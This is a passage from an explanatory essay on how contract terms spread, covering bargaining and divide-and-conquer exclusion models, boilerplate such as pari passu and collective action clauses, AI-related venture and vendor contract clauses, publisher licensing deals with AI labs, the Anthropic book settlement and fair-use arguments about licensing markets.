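If the firms differ only in how much each worker produces, which is the difference Marshall and Merlo built their model on, the union and the firms never both prefer a pattern. If the firms differ in other costs, such as materials or machinery, both sides can prefer one. In a market like the worked example, with the union choosing which firm bargains first, this happens when the weaker firm's other costs are at least 26 per unit higher than its rival's. The range is narrow because the model stops applying at about 34. The union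 always wants the efficient firm to bargain first, while the firms always want the inefficient one to, because it has less to give away.

A lump sum, such as Ford's signing bonus in 2015, can settle some of these disagreements. It lets one side compensate the other for accepting its preferred method without changing the cost of making another unit. With such payments, a pattern can emerge when the cost gap is about 20 per unit.

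Consumers still lose from these patterns, because if firms bargained separately, average wages would be lower and firms would produce more and charge less. Companies that buy an industry's products could therefore have good reason to lobby against a pattern that the industry and its union both like.

### Divide and conquer

In the models so far, a firm minds a term less when its rivals accept it too. Terms can also spread because each signature makes refusing worse for firms that have not signed. Economists call this tactic divide and conquer and have studied it mostly in exclusive contracts.

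Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, imagine a monopolist that asks its customers to promise never to buy from a newcomer. In their numerical example there are 100 customers, and the newcomer cannot survive if 90 of them sign. Monopoly prices cost each customer 14 but earn the seller only 10 per customer, because high prices also prevent some sales that would have benefited both sides. Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that such contracts could never be profitable. In this example, compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, but the monopoly is worth only 1,000.

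That argument assumes customers need full compensation to sign. But a customer who expects the others to sign also expects the newcomer to fail regardless, so it loses nothing by signing. When all customers decide at once, there are two stable outcomes. Either all sign for little or nothing because each expects the rest to sign, or none sign because each expects the rest to refuse.

When the seller asks customers one at a time, they lose the better outcome. Suppose 70 have signed and the seller needs 20 more signatures from the remaining 30. Keeping the newcomer out is then worth 300 to the seller, and 20 signatures cost at most 280, so it would pay for them if it had to. The next customer can work this out, knows that refusing won't save the newcomer, and signs for nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier customer, including the first. Even if nine of the 100 refused, the seller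 could get the 90 signatures it needs by paying about 65 customers a little over 900 in total. Since no early refusal changes the result, the seller doesn't have to pay anyone.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected part of the original analysis. In a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agreed that in the limit the seller can get its contracts free. They noted that the theory assumes a newcomer must reach a minimum size, and that the victims expect the tactic to succeed and cannot coordinate against it. They wrote that the three US Supreme Court cases that matter most for such contracts clearly violate these assumptions, and concluded that the theory still needed testing elsewhere.

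Some laboratory tests have used volunteers playing sellers and buyers. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) reports that sellers who approached buyers in turn shut out the rival significantly more often than sellers who made all their offers at once. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports that letting buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and offers more generous when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, but made exclusion more likely when the seller could treat buyers differently. These experiments test the reasoning of people in small groups, not the behaviour of companies with lawyers, but they suggest that the order of offers affects the outcome.

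*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyzes the general case, in which one party offers contracts to many others and each signature can affect those who refuse. If signatures hurt those who refuse, that party has a reason to sign up more people than is good for the group, since each signature makes the next one cheaper. If signatures help them, it tends to sign too few. In a takeover, for example, shareholders who sell to a raider who would loot the company hurt those who keep their shares, whereas selling to a better manager makes the remaining holders' shares more valuable.

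Early signers can do much better than late ones. In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) assume that each unsigned person is better off when more people remain unsigned. They also assume that those receiving offers never fail to coordinate, so coordination failure can't explain the result. The party seeking signatures first offers good terms to several people at once, then approaches the rest one by one with far worse terms, close to the least anyone could get without signing. If it can return to people who refused, they can sometimes force a delay, but they eventually accept.

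A uniform template can protect the weaker parties. Divide-and-conquer bargaining often relies on paying some people well and others badly, and Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that banning different contracts for different people typically reduces the waste. Identical terms can therefore stop a dominant buyer from winning over sellers one at a time, just as they let a union raise wages across an industry.

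*Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) shows that when buyers cannot see each other's offers, divide and conquer fails under plausible assumptions about what they believe. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) extends the result to labour relations and settlement talks. But secrecy also makes a first signer wary. In one of Segal's examples, a supplier sells to two competing shops. In the units used above, the three together earn most if each shop buys 25 units and sells them at 50. Once one shop has paid for its 25, the supplier and the other shop do best by trading 37.5 units, which pushes the price down to 37.5. A shop that can't see the later deal therefore won't pay full price for its own units.

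### Which assumptions fit AI labs

The pattern models apply only where one party deals with all the firms, and AI labs do meet such parties. The American Federation of Teachers is talking to several labs about one standard, and the Pentagon buys from most of the large ones. In content licensing, a few labs deal with a great many publishers instead. The divide-and-conquer model is the better starting point there, with the lab as the central party and each publisher deciding whether to sign.

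The labs also sell similar products to the same customers, so each has reason to care whether its rivals bear the same costs, especially costs that grow with use, such as a payment for every quoted article or a safety check on every answer. A fixed yearly licence fee costs a lab the same whether or not its rivals pay one, so the prospect of a matching deal shouldn't soften its bargaining much. Most of the school standard's duties, such as reporting a breach within 72 hours, look closer to fixed costs. The ban on using student data for targeted advertising is an exception, because a lab gives up revenue that could grow with every student. A rule that delays a model's release doesn't raise the cost of each answer, but a lab that waits alone loses customers in the meantime, so it also has reason to want its rivals to follow the rule.

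The assumption in these models that fits AI labs worst is that a firm without a deal produces nothing. This is doubtful even for carmakers. Marshall and Merlo cite a survey in which 77% of firms said they would consider replacement workers during a strike. A lab that turns down the teachers' union loses far less than a struck factory, because it can keep selling to every school district that doesn't insist on the standard. It can therefore hold out for better terms than the models predict.

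The Pentagon can threaten to exclude a firm more credibly than a car union can. The union in the worked example has only two firms, so refusing to deal with one costs it over 300 in wages. A department with seven suppliers under contract gives up much less by leaving one out, unless that lab can do something the others can't. The teachers' union is in between. It can do without any one signature, but its standard will protect far fewer students if Google, the largest supplier to schools, doesn't sign.

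The entry argument applies only if newcomers have to accept the same terms. Nothing obliges a new or foreign AI company to sign the teachers' standard, so Microsoft and Anthropic cannot rely on it to keep competitors out. That would change if a state wrote the standard into law or if districts refused to buy from companies that hadn't signed it. Either step would give both companies a commercial reason to welcome it, whatever they think of the standard's merits. Creane and Davidson's idea that a firm could accept a uniform rule as insurance may fit the labs better. The lead in AI has changed hands often, so a lab that is ahead this year can't be sure of getting the best terms next year if every deal is separate.

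The assumption that each signature hurts those who have not signed is doubtful for publishers. It probably holds when they offer much the same thing, since a lab with licences from five general newspapers has little need of a sixth. But a specialist archive that nobody can replace keeps its value however many others sign. There is also no obvious number of signatures that settles the outcome, as 90 does for the newcomer, so one publisher's refusal still has some effect. And because most of the publicly known licences have confidential terms, it is harder for a lab to scare publishers into signing by citing generous earlier deals, and harder for the first signer to know whether it sold too cheaply.

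## How contract wording spreads by copying

Strikes and the order of bargaining help explain how a contested term, such as a wage, spreads from one contract to the next. But negotiators never argue about most of the words they sign. In the Harbour and Lakeside example, the lab's lawyers copied the 45-day deadline without discussion. Lawyers call such text boilerplate, meaning standard wording they reuse from deal to deal with little negotiation.

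### Why lawyers reuse clauses nobody fought for

Copying a clause takes seconds, while writing a new one can take hours, and the other side's lawyers then have to study it. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) analyses two other advantages of common wording, which would remain even if drafting took no effort. Lawyers know how a long-used clause works, and courts may already have ruled on it (a learning effect). When many people use the same clause, a new ruling on one contract also helps to settle the meaning of the others (a network effect). In bond markets, uniform wording also helps traders, who can easily price a contract they already know, as Gelpern and Gulati note in *Innovation after the revolution*.

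These advantages can keep a worse clause in use. Suppose a government wants to borrow $1 billion, and its lawyers have found a better clause worth $200,000 a year to it. Investors who have never seen the clause demand an extra 0.05 percentage points of interest, which costs $500,000 a year, so the government loses $300,000 a year by going first. If every other government already used the clause, investors would demand nothing extra and the government would gain the full $200,000. Each government would therefore rather wait for the others to adopt the clause.

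Lawyers also have their own reasons to copy. If a standard clause fails, it fails for everybody, so a client can hardly blame one firm for using it, but a lawyer whose new clause fails has to explain why they departed from the norm. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, by Gulati and Scott, draws on more than 200 interviews to study this behaviour among lawyers who write government bond contracts. Its explanations include risk aversion, office routine and free riding, in which no firm wants to pay to invent a clause that rivals can copy for nothing.

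### A clause that its drafters could not explain

Gulati and Scott's main case is the pari passu clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), in which a government promises bondholders that its debts will rank equally. On a narrow reading, the government only promises not to rank these bondholders behind its other creditors. On a broad reading, it also promises not to pay the others unless it pays these bondholders too.

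The difference matters after a default. Suppose nine out of ten bondholders swap their bonds for new ones worth less, and the tenth refuses. On the narrow reading, the government can pay the nine and ignore the holdout, but on the broad reading it must also pay the holdout if it pays the nine, which makes refusing much more attractive.

In 2000 a Belgian court accepted the broad reading in a case against Peru, which then paid. According to Gulati and Scott, neither borrowers nor lenders wanted this result. The standard theory predicts that lawyers would have rewritten the clause to rule it out, but in the vast majority of later contracts they made almost no attempt to clarify it. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal book reviews, most of the lawyers who drafted these contracts could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning.

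The disputed wording even became more common. Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012), a post on a debt law blog, sorted the clauses into three groups: those that promise only equal ranking, those that arguably imply equal payment, and those that come close to promising equal payment explicitly. Nearly half of the bonds issued in the 2000s fell into the middle group, whose wording works like Argentina's. Argentina spent years in court over its clause, and some of the creditors who had refused its restructuring offers eventually won a large payout.

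Inertia may not fully explain why the clause survived, because rewriting a clause can backfire. Walter (2026), in *Insurance Gaps Mean Tech Acquisitions Can Inherit AI Liabilities*, points out that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion in an insurance policy as evidence that the older policy covered the risk. A government with billions in old bonds outstanding could fear that courts would draw a similar inference from a reworded clause in its new bonds. But lawyers who kept the clause for that reason would have been able to say so, and few had a consistent explanation of any kind.

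The pari passu clause is an extreme case of lock-in, because most drafters no longer knew why it was there. Such wording can do damage long after people have stopped thinking about it. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) describe in *Contractual Landmines* how a party can use an old defect as leverage in a later dispute, and they see a particular risk that borrowers will do this in bond markets.

### How Mexico changed the standard

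Another clause in the same kind of bond did change quickly. Government bonds under New York law traditionally required every bondholder to consent to changes in key financial terms. A collective action clause lets a large majority, often 75%, agree to a change that binds the rest, so a few holdouts can't block a deal.

In 1997, Kazakhstan included a collective action clause with a 75% threshold in a New York law bond. Few people noticed and almost no one copied it, as Gelpern and Gulati recount in *Public Symbol in Private Contract*. In February 2003, Mexico issued a $1 billion bond with the same threshold, which drew applause and criticism from finance ministers and the press. Within a year, collective action clauses went from the exception to the norm in New York law bonds.

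Mexico was a far more visible borrower than Kazakhstan, whose issue was only $350 million. Together with Brazil, Russia and Turkey, Mexico accounted for more than half the value of a leading index of emerging-market bonds. It also showed that a government could go first without paying higher interest, because investors asked for about the same interest as on its older New York law bonds, or slightly less. In the worked example, that removes the $500,000 penalty that kept every government waiting.

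Political pressure mattered too. The G7 governments had supported the clauses in summit statements for years. The International Monetary Fund was also promoting a treaty that would have let a majority of a country's creditors bind the rest by law. One published explanation is that borrowers and investors adopted the clauses to prevent the treaty. But the G7 doesn't seem to have used threats or bribes, and financial regulators refused to make the clauses compulsory.

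Gelpern and Gulati collected more than 100 accounts from people involved, few of whom thought the clauses were very important. No official from an emerging market said that a country had switched because the clauses could change the course of a crisis. Instead, people said countries switched to show support for a new approach to crises, win political favour and build a reputation. The early movers all worried about a penalty for innovating, and none admitted to expecting the whole market to follow.

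Mexico's bond was therefore a template in a limited sense. Other governments probably followed its decision to switch but took much of the language from elsewhere. Official pressure alone can't easily explain why the market moved when it did, because the pressure had been there for years. Seven trade associations had circulated draft model clauses in January 2003, a few weeks before Mexico's issue, and the wording of later bonds may have drawn on those drafts or on an official drafting group's work.

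A similar sequence began in 2014, after the International Capital Market Association published a new version of the clauses. Kazakhstan used it in English-law bonds in early October, and some observers doubted that others would follow, especially in New York. Credit Slips' *ICMA CACs v. 2.0* (2014) reported in November that Mexico had filed to use a version in New York, and called it "a big deal".

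### How much text do trade treaties share?

Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, measured shared wording in 211 English-language trade agreements, each between two parties and signed between 1954 and 2009. They used software to compare every agreement with those signed in the same or earlier years, more than 22,000 pairs in all, and counted any run of five or more identical words as a match. They left out the opening and closing sentences and most annexes.

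On average, an agreement shared 58% of its text with its closest match. The median was 69%, and the most common range was 85% to 89%. Counting only whole matching sentences lowered the overlap by about 10% on average, so the finding doesn't depend on stock phrases. According to the abstract of the later, published study, reprinted by Marginal Revolution in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least 100 agreements took 80% or more of their contents from a single treaty.

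These are the six closest pairs in the 2015 study:

| Party to both agreements | Partner in one | Partner in the other | Shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Bosnia and Herzegovina (2003) | Moldova (2003) | 99% |
| European Free Trade Association | Estonia (1995) | Latvia (1995) | 97% |
| Turkey | Slovakia (1997) | Czech Republic (1997) | 96% |
| Lithuania | Slovakia (1996) | Czech Republic (1995) | 94% |
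| Ukraine | Azerbaijan (1995) | Turkmenistan (1994) | 93% |
| European Community | Norway (1973) | Switzerland and Liechtenstein (1972) | 93% |

Since every pair shares a party, these governments were mostly reusing their own text. The teachers' union did the same when it took its school standard from Microsoft to Anthropic. Allee and Elsig suggest that weak governments and powerful ones copy the most, the weak to save effort and the powerful to spread their preferred rules.

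In each of the three closest pairs, both agreements were signed within a single year. Their drafters may have worked on both texts at once, in which case neither agreement was a template for the other. Something like this happened with Canada's 2008 agreement with Peru, whose procurement annexes included a schedule for Colombia. Canada signed its agreement with Colombia a week later, so the stray schedule proves copying but doesn't prove that the text came from an agreement already signed.

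Treaty language clearly spreads by copying, but it is much harder to identify the agreement that started it, partly because treaties overlap so much. Among the agreements that copied most, the second-closest match often shared 80% of the text or more. Allee and Elsig concede that many of these agreements would look much the same if their closest match had never existed.

### AI contracts

Venture capital contracts, under which investors buy shares in young companies, now have standard wording on AI. In contracts for businesses buying AI services, however, lawyers still rely heavily on wording written before generative AI.

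Investors and founders usually start from the model contracts of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes them as the industry benchmark. In 2024 the association added a set of promises about generative AI to its share purchase agreement. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) sets out what a company has to promise:

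- It uses generative AI tools in line with their licences and the law.
- It doesn't enter sensitive personal data, trade secrets or confidential information, unless the tool's provider won't use the inputs for training or to improve its service.
- It hasn't used the tools to develop intellectual property in a way that it believes would materially affect its ownership.

The law firm Day Pitney notes that the exception for confidential information probably requires a company to buy a paid version of the tool. The wording of a form can therefore affect which AI products start-ups buy.

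The October 2024 edition defines generative AI tools as technology "capable of automatically producing various types of content" from a user's prompts, such as source code, text, images, audio and synthetic data. Two lawyers who quoted the definition for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that parties to corporate deals were converging on a new "canon" of AI promises. They also wrote that AI lawyers in general worked in a "greenfield", without the stock of forms that other fields have. Both descriptions can be true, because corporate deals already had a common form to amend.

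Similar language has since appeared outside venture capital. Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from the merger agreement of JFB Construction Holdings. Like the venture form, the clause uses the label "Generative AI Tools" and covers property the company "intended to maintain as proprietary". A shared phrase that specific is good evidence of a common source, although the merger clause's test is what effects one could reasonably expect and the venture form's test is what the company believes. Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments* reports that the model contract British investors use also gained AI promises in 2025.

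Contracts based on the venture form look alike because they share a drafter, not because they copy a first deal, so the form isn't a template in the strict sense. It is also easier to correct than bond boilerplate because the association's lawyers review the forms about once a year, according to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*. NVCA (2026) announced updates to seven of them in November. But Foley & Lardner warns that many regular investors update their own term sheets less often, so old wording can remain in them.

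Contracts for technology services have changed much less. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI rarely appeared. Public filings cover only some contracts, so the search may miss smaller deals. The *2026 State of Contracts Report* (2026) from Spellbook, a company that sells contract software, found clauses on AI use in 18% of agreements for online software. Spellbook says these clauses didn't exist as a separate type two years earlier.

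Sellers of AI products have mostly reused contracts written for online software, as Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* explains. The customer pays for access, the vendor caps its liability, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. Those terms made sense when a person made every important decision, but they fit less well when an AI agent carries out the work. Some large buyers now want promises about performance and the right to audit. Vendors are resisting, so the old wording survives partly because it suits them. It also survives because many providers add AI features to existing software without properly updating the terms, according to Baker Donelson's *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier*.

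Some customers attach a separate set of AI terms instead, as they began doing with data-processing terms a few years ago. Data-processing terms became fairly uniform partly because European privacy law prescribes much of their content, but no comparable law exists for AI vendor contracts. ZwillGen's *For Lawyers, AI May Increase Work Negotiating Contracts* (2026) reports that lawyers now spend more time on each vendor agreement, partly because no standard language exists.

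Insurance has a central drafter, as venture capital does. The Insurance Services Office writes standard forms and licenses them to insurers, which is why policies from different companies often match almost word for word. Walter reports that the office has issued three exclusions for losses from generative AI, dated January 2026, which commercial insurers can now add to their policies. A customer might receive one at renewal without noticing. AI vendors and their customers have no central drafter, though the US government can put the same clause in all its AI contracts. Labs have copied parts of one another's safety frameworks without a common form.

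## Licensing deals between AI labs and owners of content

No central body drafts content licences, and most are confidential, so publishers can seldom copy one another's. If early deals became templates, it was probably because labs offered new publishers the same terms that earlier ones had signed.

### The main deals

In July 2023 the Associated Press news agency licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI. Digiday's *2024 in review* (2024) dates the wave of publisher deals from that agreement. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, signed next, and the New York Times sued OpenAI two weeks later. By the end of May 2024 the Financial Times, the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, had also signed with OpenAI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals with publishers in the second half of 2025, according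 to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (2025).

In the table, "official" means one of the parties published the figure, and "press" means it comes only from news reports. According to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations firm's running list of more than 40 deals, both parties have confirmed only a minority of them.

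| Date | Seller and buyer | Price and length | What the buyer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AP and OpenAI | Undisclosed; two years (press) | Train on part of the text archive |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer and OpenAI | Tens of millions of euros over three years (press) | Train; show summaries with links |
| Early 2024 | Reddit with Google and others | $203 million in all, over two to three years (official); about $60 million a year from Google (press) | Train on posts and display them |
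| April 2024 | Financial Times and OpenAI | Undisclosed | Train; show summaries with links |
| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's products (press) | Display articles; improve its products |
| October 2024 | Reuters and Meta | Undisclosed; multi-year (official) | Answer questions about the news |
| May 2025 | New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year (press); multi-year (official) | Train; show summaries and excerpts |
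| December 2025 | CNN, Fox News, USA Today, People Inc. and others with Meta | Undisclosed; multi-year (official) | Show articles in Meta's assistant, with links |
| First half of 2026 | News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year (press) | Use articles in its AI products |
| First half of 2026 | Reach and Amazon | Depends on usage; rate undisclosed | Use articles in its Nova model and Alexa |

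Reddit is the odd one out, because its users wrote the posts it sells.

Two more deals came in November 2026. Anthropic had long relied on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, but *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that it had paid AP, which was therefore the first news publisher to sign with each lab. Condé Nast, which owns Vogue and the New Yorker, signed a multi-year licence with Meta. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the public learned of the deal from Condé Nast's former chief executive, Roger Lynch.

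Publishers have also used lawsuits to reach deals. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled with OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. It also reports around a dozen claims against OpenAI and around six against Perplexity.

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written prompts, in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Warner settled with both companies in November, and all three settlements included licences. In the same weeks, Universal and Warner each announced a partnership with Stability AI, and the major labels signed with Klay, another music start-up. None of the companies published a price. Universal's deal with Udio and Warner's with Suno both let artists decide whether to take part. Each label had reason enough to insist on this term without copying the other, because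 its stars would soon have revolted if it had licensed their voices without asking them.

### What the contracts have in common

In most news licences, the lab pays a fixed fee, sometimes with a variable fee that rises with use, and gets training rights, display rights or both. Training rights let the lab use articles to adjust a model's parameters, and the model keeps what it learned after the licence ends. Display rights let a chatbot summarise or quote an article when it answers a user, but these rights are worth little without a steady supply of new articles. The publisher usually gets attribution, with links to its site, and some access to the lab's technology. It also has to deliver the text, often through a live feed or a bulk copy of the archive, as Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* explains.

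Axel Springer's agreement with OpenAI is a more likely template than AP's earlier one for deals that cover both training and display in ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted AP's archive for training, and the two companies announced nothing about showing AP stories in ChatGPT. Axel Springer let OpenAI train on its articles, including those behind a paywall, and show summaries of them in ChatGPT with attribution and links. Four months later, the Financial Times agreed to nearly the same terms, letting OpenAI train on articles from both sides of its paywall and show summaries in ChatGPT with links, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024).

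The similarity may come from OpenAI's sales material, though. In May 2024 Adweek reported on slides in which OpenAI offered publishers a "guaranteed value" for access to their content and a "variable value" that depended on how many users engaged with it. A publisher that received those slides would have ended up with much the same deal structure even if Axel Springer had never signed. The school agreements may likewise resemble each other because of the teachers' union's draft.

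The evidence is better for Meta. The AI Track's *Meta Signs Content-Licensing Deals with CNN, Fox News, and Other Major Publishers* reported that, when Meta signed these deals in December 2025, a spokesperson said they were structurally similar to its 2024 agreement with Reuters. Under these multi-year agreements, Meta pays an undisclosed sum and must provide attribution and links. Meta wrote or approved all of the contracts, so its remark is good evidence that the Reuters agreement probably served as the template for their structure. However, multi-year terms and links are common in this market. Proving that Meta also reused the detailed terms would require a distinctive shared clause, such as Lakeside's 75-word limit, and only the parties can see the clauses that might contain one.

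The structure of the early deals hasn't become fixed. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training rights are becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Payment is also shifting from fixed sums towards usage-based fees, such as those Amazon pays Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a collective licence whose payments depend on how much of an article an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. An article that only helps to check a fact might earn less, according to Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026).

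### Why the prices are so far apart

Firm figures come mostly from companies that had to inform shareholders. Reddit published the total for its data licences in the prospectus for its 2024 share offering. Informa, the British owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors in 2024 that Microsoft would pay it an initial fee of more than $10 million. Only estimates are available for most other deals.

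| Seller and buyer | Payment per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some publishers, offers from OpenAI | $1–5 million | Press, January 2024 |
| Dotdash Meredith, from OpenAI | At least $16 million | Press estimate from its owner's accounts |
| New York Times, from Amazon | $20–25 million | Press |
| News Corp, from OpenAI | About $50 million | Press; five-year total divided by five |
| News Corp, from Meta | Up to $50 million | Press |
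| Reddit, from Google | About $60 million | Press |
| Reddit, all data licences in 2024 | At least $66.4 million | Official forecast |

The top of this range is more than ten times the bottom, and the size of the seller doesn't explain the difference. The Times had revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024, and Amazon's fee is roughly 1% of that. Reddit had half as much revenue, and about 5% of it came from data licences.

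Bargaining power explains more. Nobody can replace Reddit's archive of conversations, which grows every day, while one general newspaper can largely stand in for another. News Corp had many titles to offer and enough money for a long lawsuit, whereas most news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit, as Columbia Journalism Review pointed out. Buyers also differ in how much they spend. Media Minute, a newsletter from a company that sells software to magazines, cites estimates that OpenAI spends as much as $500 million a year on licences, more than half of the whole industry's spending.

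News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta, made two years apart, work out to about the same amount per year. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, because News Corp knew what OpenAI was paying and is unlikely to have opened negotiations with Meta at a lower price. The actual payments may differ considerably, though, because the OpenAI figure is an average that includes credits and the Meta figure is a maximum.

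Other sellers can't use News Corp's price in this way. They have only a newspaper's estimate of the total, without the number of articles, the limits on excerpts or the share that OpenAI pays in credits. The lab they are negotiating with knows all of that. Confidentiality therefore probably widens the spread of prices as well as hiding it, since a publisher that can't show what a similar publisher got has a weaker argument for getting the same.

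Book publishing comes closer to having a price per title. In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some of its authors to license their books to an AI company, which press reports identified as Microsoft, for $5,000 per title over three years, with half going to the author. A far better-known figure came from a lawsuit ten months later, when Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies.

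### The $3,000 book

Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its models on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of millions of books from pirate websites (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic then settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

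The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books when the court approved the settlement, AP (2026) reported. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

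The settlement is the price of avoiding a trial, which few companies would risk given the possible damages. American law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copied, without proving any loss. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $362 million and $72 billion. The settlement is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

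Other claimants now use the figure. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, lawyers already cite the amount per book in later cases as a benchmark for damages. It fits some of them much better than others:

- **Owners of registered books that a lab took from a pirate site.** Their position is the same as that of the Bartz class, so $3,000 is a natural opening figure.
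- **Owners of unregistered works.** They generally can't claim the fixed amounts and would have to prove an actual loss, which may be small.
- **Newspapers.** Labs mostly took their articles from the open web, and the number of works is in dispute from the start, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as a single work. At $3,000 apiece, a million articles would cost $3 billion, twelve times the reported value of News Corp's five-year licence.
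- **Authors who want to sell a training licence.** For them the figure may mislead. Under Alsup's ruling a lab could buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it lawfully, so its alternative to a $3,000 licence might be a $20 paperback.

HarperCollins' $5,000 fee was higher than the settlement figure, even though it was agreed earlier and covered only three years. However, it paid for permission that Alsup later ruled was unnecessary.

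No later settlement has yet shown whether $3,000 per book is a template. Another settlement near that amount would be strong evidence that it is, because the law permits anything from $750 to $150,000 and gives no reason to choose $3,000.

### When a licence becomes evidence

Early licences can also affect owners who never see them, through fair use law. One of the four factors US courts weigh in deciding whether copying is fair is its effect on the market for the work, including markets the owner might enter later. If labs pay publishers for training data, a publisher suing a lab that used its articles without a licence can argue that it lost a fee other publishers collect.

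The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, made this argument in October in the combined cases against OpenAI in New York. The section of its brief on "robust licensing markets" relies on the Axel Springer agreement, the record companies' deals with Stability AI and Klay, Getty Images' deal with Perplexity and the New York Times' deal with Amazon. The brief cites the AP agreement elsewhere. OpenAI now has to respond to an argument based partly on its own contracts with Axel Springer and AP, and the Times, one of the publishers suing it, can cite what Amazon pays.

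A lab that buys a licence may therefore pay more than the fee. Suppose unpaid publishers have claims that would cost a lab $2 billion if it lost, and its lawyers put the chance of losing at 30%. If a new $5 million licence gives those publishers more evidence and raises that chance to 30.5%, the lab's expected loss rises by $10 million. The licence then costs the lab $15 million, although the seller gets only $5 million, so the lab might well refuse a price that both sides would otherwise accept.

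Licences also harm other labs. When Amazon signs one, OpenAI's defence against publishers' lawsuits becomes harder, and Amazon bears none of that harm. In the terms of the divide-and-conquer models, each signature hurts the labs that haven't signed. It also helps publishers that haven't signed, since they can sue and benefit from licences that others negotiated.

Labs can reduce this cost by leaving training out of the contract or by calling the contract something else. Google's first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, did not mention licensing. Tobitt reported that Google described them as building on existing partnerships. Google may have been acting out of legal caution, but it was already paying many of the same publishers through its News Showcase scheme, so extending those contracts was also easy. Training rights may have declined in Kelly's deals because lawyers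 want them out, or because labs get more value from fresh articles for answering questions than from another archive.

### The circularity objection

Critics object that counting an unpaid licensing fee as harm is circular. A lab owes a fee for training only if training is not fair use, so a court that counts the unpaid fee as harm has already assumed the answer to the question it is supposed to decide. Any owner could claim to have lost a fee for the disputed use, and the fourth fair use factor would then go against every defendant.

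A second feedback loop runs through the licensing market. Cautious companies pay for licences they may not need, because a licence costs less than a lawsuit. Courts then see a market and conclude that the use requires a licence, which makes the next company more cautious. *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) calls this "doctrinal feedback". It can happen even if the licences are quite different and nobody copies a contract, as long as companies sign them for fear of litigation.

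Courts have had a partial answer since 1994, when a federal appeals court in New York ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles although a clearing house sold licences for photocopying. The court acknowledged the danger of circularity and said that only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets" count. That rules out fanciful markets, but it does little about the second kind of circularity, because a market that grew out of caution can still be a developed one.

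Judges and officials have split over how to apply this to AI.

| Decision | Date | Do lost training fees count against the copier? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, trial court | February 2025 | Yes, and a potential market is enough |
| US Copyright Office report | May 2025 | Yes, where licences are available or feasible |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | June 2025 | No, the law gives authors no claim to that market |
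| Kadrey v. Meta | June 2025 | No, counting them would be circular |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, appeal | September 2026 | Yes, the market is "rapidly developing" |

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress and whose views don't bind courts, took a middle position. It wrote that unlicensed use will be disfavoured where licences can meet the needs of AI training, but that where the obstacles to licensing prove insurmountable, there is no functioning market to harm and the fourth factor may favour the lab. On this view, the early deals are important because they show that licensing is feasible for the kinds of work they cover, though they would show much less about other kinds, such as millions of personal blogs.

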